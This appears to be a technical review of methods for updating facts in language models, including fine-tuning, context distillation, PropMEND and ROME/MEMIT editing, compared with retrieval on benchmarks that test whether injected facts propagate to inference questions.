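The side effects varied by model. On HumanEval, a set of unrelated programming problems, fine-tuning on solved problems cut DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's single-attempt score from 67.1% to 37.3% and CodeLlama's from 39.8% to 17.0%. DeepSeek-Coder v1 improved slightly, from 49.3% to 52.5%. In *CodeSync*, a later and larger benchmark of library changes, 14 models struggled even with more advanced training methods.

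### Whether newer models still have the gap

In *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested recall and use of new facts separately with a benchmark, the Knowledge Update Playground. They invented a change for each of 1,000 real entities, such as companies and landmarks, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about each change. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these articles and on real news about the same entities, using continued pretraining, which is further training to predict the next word in new text.

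*Direct probes* are questions about the change itself. When the old fact was one of four options, Llama answered 45.1% correctly and Mistral 40.4%, each with its best training method. *Indirect probes* require the model to apply the change without being told which entity is relevant. In one invented change, the Edinburgh International Science Festival stops accepting private sponsorship. The indirect question is which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, and a model fails if it lists the festival.

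On 60 indirect questions, the models' answers reflected the new fact 0.3–3.0% of the time and the old fact 78–85% of the time. The old-fact rate is the better measure of failure, because an answer can be correct without mentioning the change, for example by leaving the festival off the list. Li and Goyal chose entities for which both models had answered the direct multiple-choice questions correctly, so forgetting is unlikely to explain most of the failures, although some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

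Putting the correct articles in the prompt raised the share of answers reflecting the new fact to 69.6%, but 25.5% still reflected the old one. When the system had to find the articles itself, only 16.8% reflected the new fact. Retrieval is probably harder here because the question doesn't name the entity that changed.

Li and Goyal also found that perplexity on the training articles was no lower for changes the models got right than for those they got wrong, so a falling training loss isn't reliable evidence that a model has learned the facts. *Entity Cloze By Date* uses perplexity differently, to score sentences that the model hasn't trained on.

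In *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, WikiDYK, from the "Did you know" facts on Wikipedia's main page. The version they published at the ACL conference in 2026 has 12,290 facts and 77,180 questions. One fact is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of his song "Gold Digger" from a woman's point of view. To test recall, they ask the model for the song's name. In a harder question, which they call a portability question, they describe West without naming him and ask for the same song.

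After training on question-and-answer versions of all the facts, Llama 3.1 8B got 6.9% of the recall questions right, up from 1.9%, but its score on portability questions stayed at 1.0%. Flan-T5, a much smaller model that can use the words on both sides of a blank, reached 46.1% on recall but only 3.9% on portability. With retrieval and no training, Llama scored 25.9% on recall and 21.0% on portability, a far smaller difference than Flan-T5's.

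These portability scores are difficult to interpret for two reasons. Llama had failed to learn most of the facts, so it could hardly be expected to use them. And the answer to the harder question is still "Gold Digger", so the question tests whether the model can recognise a description more than whether it can draw a new conclusion.

Dai and colleagues' models had memorised almost everything, so their results are clearer evidence of a gap between recalling facts and using them. Larger models did only somewhat better. Llama's accuracy on the biomedical questions that combine two facts rose from 10.2% with 1 billion parameters to 18.2% with 8 billion. The models did much better (77–87%) on questions that asked what two entities have in common, where they had already learned to give the same answer for each entity separately. A question that seems to require reasoning can be easy if training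 has already made the answer likely, which fits the earlier finding about word overlap.

Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, describe the same weakness in the newer Qwen3-4B: after ordinary fine-tuning, it can recall facts in the format it trained on but often fails when the wording changes or a question combines several facts. So the problem is not limited to models from 2022 and 2023. However, all the models in these later weight-update experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results may not apply to the much stronger models that leading companies now offer.

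### A checklist for judging an update

- **Recall:** Ask for the injected fact in several different wordings. If the model fails here, its mistakes on harder questions say little about reasoning.
- **Inference:** Ask questions whose answers follow from the fact but don't appear in the training text, such as Burnham's birth year, and check that the model got them wrong before the update.
- **Unrelated facts:** Test closely related facts, such as who won the 2024 general election, as well as distant ones. Also run a general test of ability, since an update can damage skills that have nothing to do with the fact.
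- **Comparison with prepending:** Give the original model the same questions with the fact in its prompt. If it still fails, the questions may be too hard for it or may need information that the fact doesn't provide. It's worth trying the fact after the question too, which worked better in early experiments for *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026).
- **Control text:** Repeat the update with a similar text about something else, and do the same for prepending. Only the improvement beyond this control is evidence that the model learned the fact.

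## Training in a new fact so that the model can reason with it

Choi's group has tried to make facts in a model's weights as usable as facts in its prompt, using context distillation in 2023 and the hypernetwork method PropMEND in 2025.

### Context distillation

*Context distillation* means training a model so that its predictions without a text in the prompt match its predictions with that text. In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Shankar Padmanabhan, Choi and three co-authors applied it to definitions of new entities.

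First, a language model, either GPT-3.5 or the model that needs updating, writes five continuations of the definition, each up to 40 tokens long. If a continuation doesn't mention the entity, the researchers add the entity's name at the front.

Two copies of the model then read each continuation. One copy, the teacher, also has the definition in its prompt, and the other, the student, does not. At every position, both assign a probability to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For a definition d and a continuation c of n tokens, in which the entity's name ends at token ℓ, the loss is

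L = (1/(n − ℓ)) × Σ_{j=ℓ+1}^{n} KL( P_teacher(· | d, c_{<j}) ‖ P_student(· | c_{<j}) )

Here c_{<j} is the part of the continuation before token j. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The loss leaves out every token up to the end of the entity's name. The text hasn't yet identified the entity when those tokens are predicted, so training on them could change the student's predictions about unrelated things.

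In one continuation, "Dhaka" became much more likely when the definition mentioned Bangladesh, while in another the probability of "asset" barely changed when the definition was added. Suppose the teacher gives "Dhaka" a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.01. If all other words are grouped together, the divergence is about 1.6, which pushes the student's weights strongly to change. Where the definition makes no difference, the divergence is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same continuations would raise the probability of every word in them, including any details the generator made up.

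The researchers tested the method on entities from 2022 in *Entity Cloze By Date*, where lower perplexity is better, and on Entity Inferences:

| Method | GPT-Neo, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | GPT-Neo, Entity Inferences | GPT-Neo, similar entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 31.0 | 8.6 | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning on definition and continuations | 28.9 | 8.9 | 66.5% | 28.8% |
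| MEND | 35.2 | not reported | 41.8% | 34.4% |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 26.0 | 8.0 | 61.8% | 32.6% |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 25.3 | 7.8 | 65.9% | 32.5% |
| Prepending | 21.9 | 7.2 | 60.0% | 34.1% |

On the Wikipedia sentences, distillation achieved 63% of the improvement from prepending the definition for GPT-Neo and 57% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning made Llama 2 slightly worse. On Entity Inferences, distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations beat prepending, but GPT-3.5 may have added information that wasn't in the definition.

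An ablation suggests that the student mainly learns the definition, not the continuations. With the right continuations but another entity's definition, GPT-Neo's perplexity rose from 31.0 to 33.6. With the right definition but continuations about other entities, it fell from 31.0 to 28.9. Adding the right entity's name to those continuations lowered it to 26.7, achieving most of the full method's reduction to 25.3.

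Distillation could also add up to 150 entities at once. At 150, it kept most of its benefit, although GPT-Neo's predictions about other entities got worse. It was compared with MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extends ROME to several layers and to thousands of facts at a time. MEMIT raised perplexity when adding more than 25 entities.

Distillation did less well at overwriting facts. On 150 deliberately false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, compared with 100% for ROME. The score for leaving related facts unchanged fell from 53.7% to 22.8%. So the good results for new entities may not carry over to cases like the Burnham update, where the model already has a different answer.

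### Keeping the model's other skills

The 2023 experiments used models that had only learned to predict text. The models people talk to have also had *post-training*, which teaches them to follow instructions and improves their maths and programming. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), which Choi did not co-author, adapted the method to post-trained models.

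Their version, called DiSC, doesn't need to generate continuations. It splits a document at several sentence boundaries. At each one, the teacher predicts the next sentence after reading everything before it, and the student predicts the same sentence without that context. The loss averages the divergence over the chosen sentences s_i:

L = (1/k) × Σ_i KL( P_teacher(s_i | s_1 … s_{i−1}) ‖ P_student(s_i) )

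where k is the number of sentences chosen. This is cheaper, but there is no longer a guarantee that each sentence names the entity.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on Li and Goyal's invented news articles and tested it with multiple-choice questions about the changes. They tried several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. For the last three rows below, they picked the best result among runs that lost no more than about five points on instruction following, maths or code.

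| Method | New facts | Instruction following | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning, highest score on new facts | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuning, limited losses | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| 2023 distillation method, limited losses | 32.1% | 79.4% | 49.2% | 82.3% |
| DiSC, limited losses | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

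Much of the damage from fine-tuning in the second row came from the learning rate. With a lower one, fine-tuning preserved the other skills about as well as DiSC did. DiSC's advantage is that it taught more facts (44.2% against 36.3%) for a similar loss of those skills. When Padmanabhan and colleagues limited the losses in this way, DiSC had the highest score on new knowledge in all eight combinations of model and dataset. However, these questions mainly test recall, so they don't show whether DiSC improves propagation.

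### PropMEND

Context distillation needs a separate training run for each batch of facts. PropMEND instead learns from thousands of sample facts how to turn a new one into a useful change to the model's weights. It builds on MEND, a method by Mitchell and colleagues.

Fine-tuning calculates a *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. MEND first passes the gradient through a hypernetwork and applies the altered version. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, but its gradient for a single token is the product of two vectors with 4,096 numbers each, so the hypernetwork only has to transform those two vectors.

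Training the hypernetwork involves two nested steps. The inner step computes the gradient for a sample fact, transforms it and applies it to the language model. The outer step tests the updated model and adjusts the hypernetwork to improve the result. In MEND, the sample fact is a question with its answer, and the outer step tests the model on a paraphrase of that question and penalizes changes to its predictions on an unrelated one. This does not train the hypernetwork to make the fact useful for anything except paraphrases.

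Liu and colleagues changed both losses. The inner loss is now the ordinary next-word loss on a plain-text fact f, so the fact doesn't have to be a question and answer:

L_inner = −log P_W(f)

The outer loss replaces the paraphrase with n questions q_i that follow from the fact, with answers a_i:

L_outer = −(1/n) × Σ_{i=1}^{n} log P_W̃(a_i | q_i)

W stands for the original weights and W̃ for the weights after the transformed update. Because W̃ depends on how the hypernetwork altered the gradient, training can backpropagate the error in each answer through W̃ to the hypernetwork.

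One sample text is about an invented man, Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and lived in China after retiring. The outer questions include the currency of the country where he was born and the capital of the country where he spent his adult life, neither of which is in the text. To answer the first, the updated model has to connect Jacobson to the United States and then use its existing knowledge about the dollar. The hypernetwork learns from the answers to such questions during practice, but when it later receives a new fact, it gets only the text.

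### How far PropMEND generalises

Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdit, a benchmark from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Each of its edits comes with questions about related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. In almost a third of the propagation questions, the answer already appears in the injected fact, so a model can succeed by copying. Liu and colleagues therefore reported the two kinds separately. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B, with another language model judging the answers:

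| Method | Answer in the injected fact | Answer not in the injected fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Continued pretraining, all layers | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT (better of two versions) | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| MEND, standard version | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| Prepending | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Continued pretraining worked very well on questions the model could answer by copying, but it didn't help on the others. PropMEND was the only weight update that helped substantially on the harder questions, where it matched prepending. But prepending is easy to match here, because this small model often failed even when the answer was in its prompt. RippleEdit also includes many obscure people and places. A model that doesn't know who Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, even if it has fully learned that he is prime minister.

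To remove that problem, Liu and colleagues built Controlled RippleEdit, the source of the Jacobson example. It combines invented people and companies with well-known real entities. The researchers also kept some entities and relations (kinds of information, such as a country's currency) out of the hypernetwork's training. They edited Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
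| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Continued pretraining, all layers | 12.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger version | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Prepending | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

PropMEND matched prepending when the entities and relations were familiar to its hypernetwork (the 0.9-point difference isn't statistically significant), but fell far behind when both were new to it. The language model itself already knew most of the underlying facts. Before any update, it answered 91.1% of the simpler versions of these questions, which name the real entity directly. The updated model's errors came mostly from failing to connect the injected fact to that knowledge.

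The larger version had a hypernetwork about 20 times as large and was trained on 7.5 times as many examples. It became almost perfect on familiar material but gained only 0.1 points on entirely new material. This suggests that the hypernetwork mostly learned to make particular kinds of fact usable, such as linking a person to a country's currency, and learned little about propagating facts in general. The result doesn't rule out a general method, because the added examples were of the familiar kind and the experiment didn't test whether more varied entities and relations would help.

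Some indirect evidence suggests that it would. In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) trained hypernetworks on 1.25 million questions from many subject areas. Accuracy on three areas held back from training improved steadily with scale, and increasing the size of the language model helped more than increasing the size of the hypernetwork. However, these hypernetworks produce extra weights directly from the facts rather than transforming a gradient, and the study excluded knowledge editing, so the finding may not apply to PropMEND.

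PropMEND's success depends almost entirely on the choice of outer questions. In a smaller version that edits only five layers, replacing those questions with paraphrases cut accuracy on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%, barely above the 8.0% before any update. Editing the top five layers instead of those just below them also lowered accuracy, to 41.2%. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), writing a ROME edit into several layers instead of one roughly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of 15.5 points. A likely reason is that the computation sometimes requires the new fact only after it has passed the edited layer.

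Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND only on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with one edit at a time and short answers. In preliminary tests, it tended to make longer answers worse. The hypernetwork can also be as large as the model it edits.

### Objections to editing weights

Any method of editing a model's knowledge needs a definition of the correct result. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) listed twelve open problems, many of them from the philosophy of belief revision. One is that a new fact often leaves several possibilities open. For example, learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't establish where the prime minister lives instead. Another is that many consequences of a new fact are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is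 venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

Questions about Burnham's birth year or Jacobson's currency avoid these difficulties because they have a single right answer, but real updates can also raise questions that don't. For example, the Burnham edit doesn't settle how confident a model should be that the previous chancellor of the exchequer is still in office. None of the propagation scores above measures whether an update changes that kind of confidence by a sensible amount.

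Hase and colleagues tested this by training a language model from scratch on generated sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, someone with a degree from an architecture school is more likely to be an architect. After they edited facts in the model, its probabilities consistently diverged from those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same information.

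They also questioned whether a few steps of next-word training can count as revising a belief, since ordinary training never teaches a model to revise its beliefs. This seems a stronger objection to plain fine-tuning than to the two methods from Choi's group, because context distillation relies on the model's ability to use a fact in its prompt, and PropMEND trains the updating process itself.

Several of the twelve problems also apply to retrieval, because a model that reads about a change must still work out what follows from it. Missing context is a bigger problem for weight edits, which typically consist of a bare statement whose source the model can't check. A retrieved page usually comes with a source and perhaps a date, which the model can use to judge whether to believe it.

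### Many updates in succession

A more practical problem is that anyone maintaining a model has to keep adding facts. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, collected over 500,000 questions from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 and used them to update five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ROME and MEMIT, accuracy collapsed within the first few hundred successive updates. MEMIT can add thousands of facts in one batch, but that evidently doesn't prevent the collapse when edits are made one after another.

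Retrieval did far better. It answered almost all of the original questions correctly and 78.6% of the rephrased ones, while at most doubling the time needed to answer. Its score on the original questions was so high partly because the system had stored the same questions and answers that the researchers tested.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, July 2026) examines how the wording of the training data affects successive updates. The researchers taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. One test question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that only repeats the fact gets credit under lenient grading, but strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. The difference between the two scores measures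 how often a model recites a fact without using it.

After one update, this gap was 27.4 percentage points when training repeated the same statement and 5.4 points when it used 24 varied questions and restatements. The varied examples didn't include any conclusions drawn from the new fact, so the model wasn't just memorising the test answers.

Variety mattered even more when facts were added one after another. After twenty successive updates to Qwen3-4B, strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. A further experiment showed that retention depended on how the later facts were worded. The model retained earlier facts about equally well whether or not their own training had been varied, as long as the training for the next ten facts was varied. Varied examples also changed the weights less than repeating one sentence did, which may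 explain part of the benefit.

Distillation did less well in this study. With the same varied prompts, the version closest to the 2023 method retained 13% accuracy on earlier facts. Versions in which the student wrote the training answers retained 27–31%, still well below direct training on varied examples. Even with the best method, the score on a small set of general tasks dropped from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty updates. An earlier version of the paper, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), concluded that putting facts in the prompt is more reliable when a model must combine them or keep them through later updates.

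### The case for updating weights

The best argument for continuing this work is that retrieval also has difficulty with reasoning. When a question in Thede and colleagues' test required two updated facts, retrieval barely improved on the original model. The question didn't include the entity linking the two facts, and the system found both only 10% of the time. A model that had properly learned the facts wouldn't need to find them first. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them.

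Irrelevant text can also make a model's predictions worse. In the 2023 distillation experiments, prepending a random definition raised GPT-Neo's perplexity by 11.9, while distilling one into its weights raised it by only 2.6. Distillation's advantage may be shrinking as models improve, since a random definition in the prompt had no effect on Llama 2.

Thede and colleagues found that a simpler way of updating weights also outperformed the specialised editors over the full set of updates, without making the model slower to use. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and combined the added weights from successive rounds of training. This method is a more realistic option than ROME or MEMIT when longer prompts are impractical.

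Careful training can work very well on a small collection of documents. *PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) raised a model's accuracy on questions about 128 Japanese news articles from 2% to as much as 82%. The method requires a lot of generated text. Each round of training used 200 paraphrases per article, or 25,600 in total, and 50 question-answer pairs per article. The model was then trained to prefer the correct answers over its own. The test questions were new, but they were generated from the same articles as the training questions, so the result is better evidence of recall than of propagation.

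Hou and colleagues use reinforcement learning to teach a model to do more than recall new facts. The model first learns the facts by fine-tuning, then practises answering varied questions, with rewards for correct answers. A model that doesn't know a fact may never produce a correct answer to reward, so they add the right answer to the model's own attempts. Like PropMEND, this method trains directly on using the fact, but separately for each new collection of documents.
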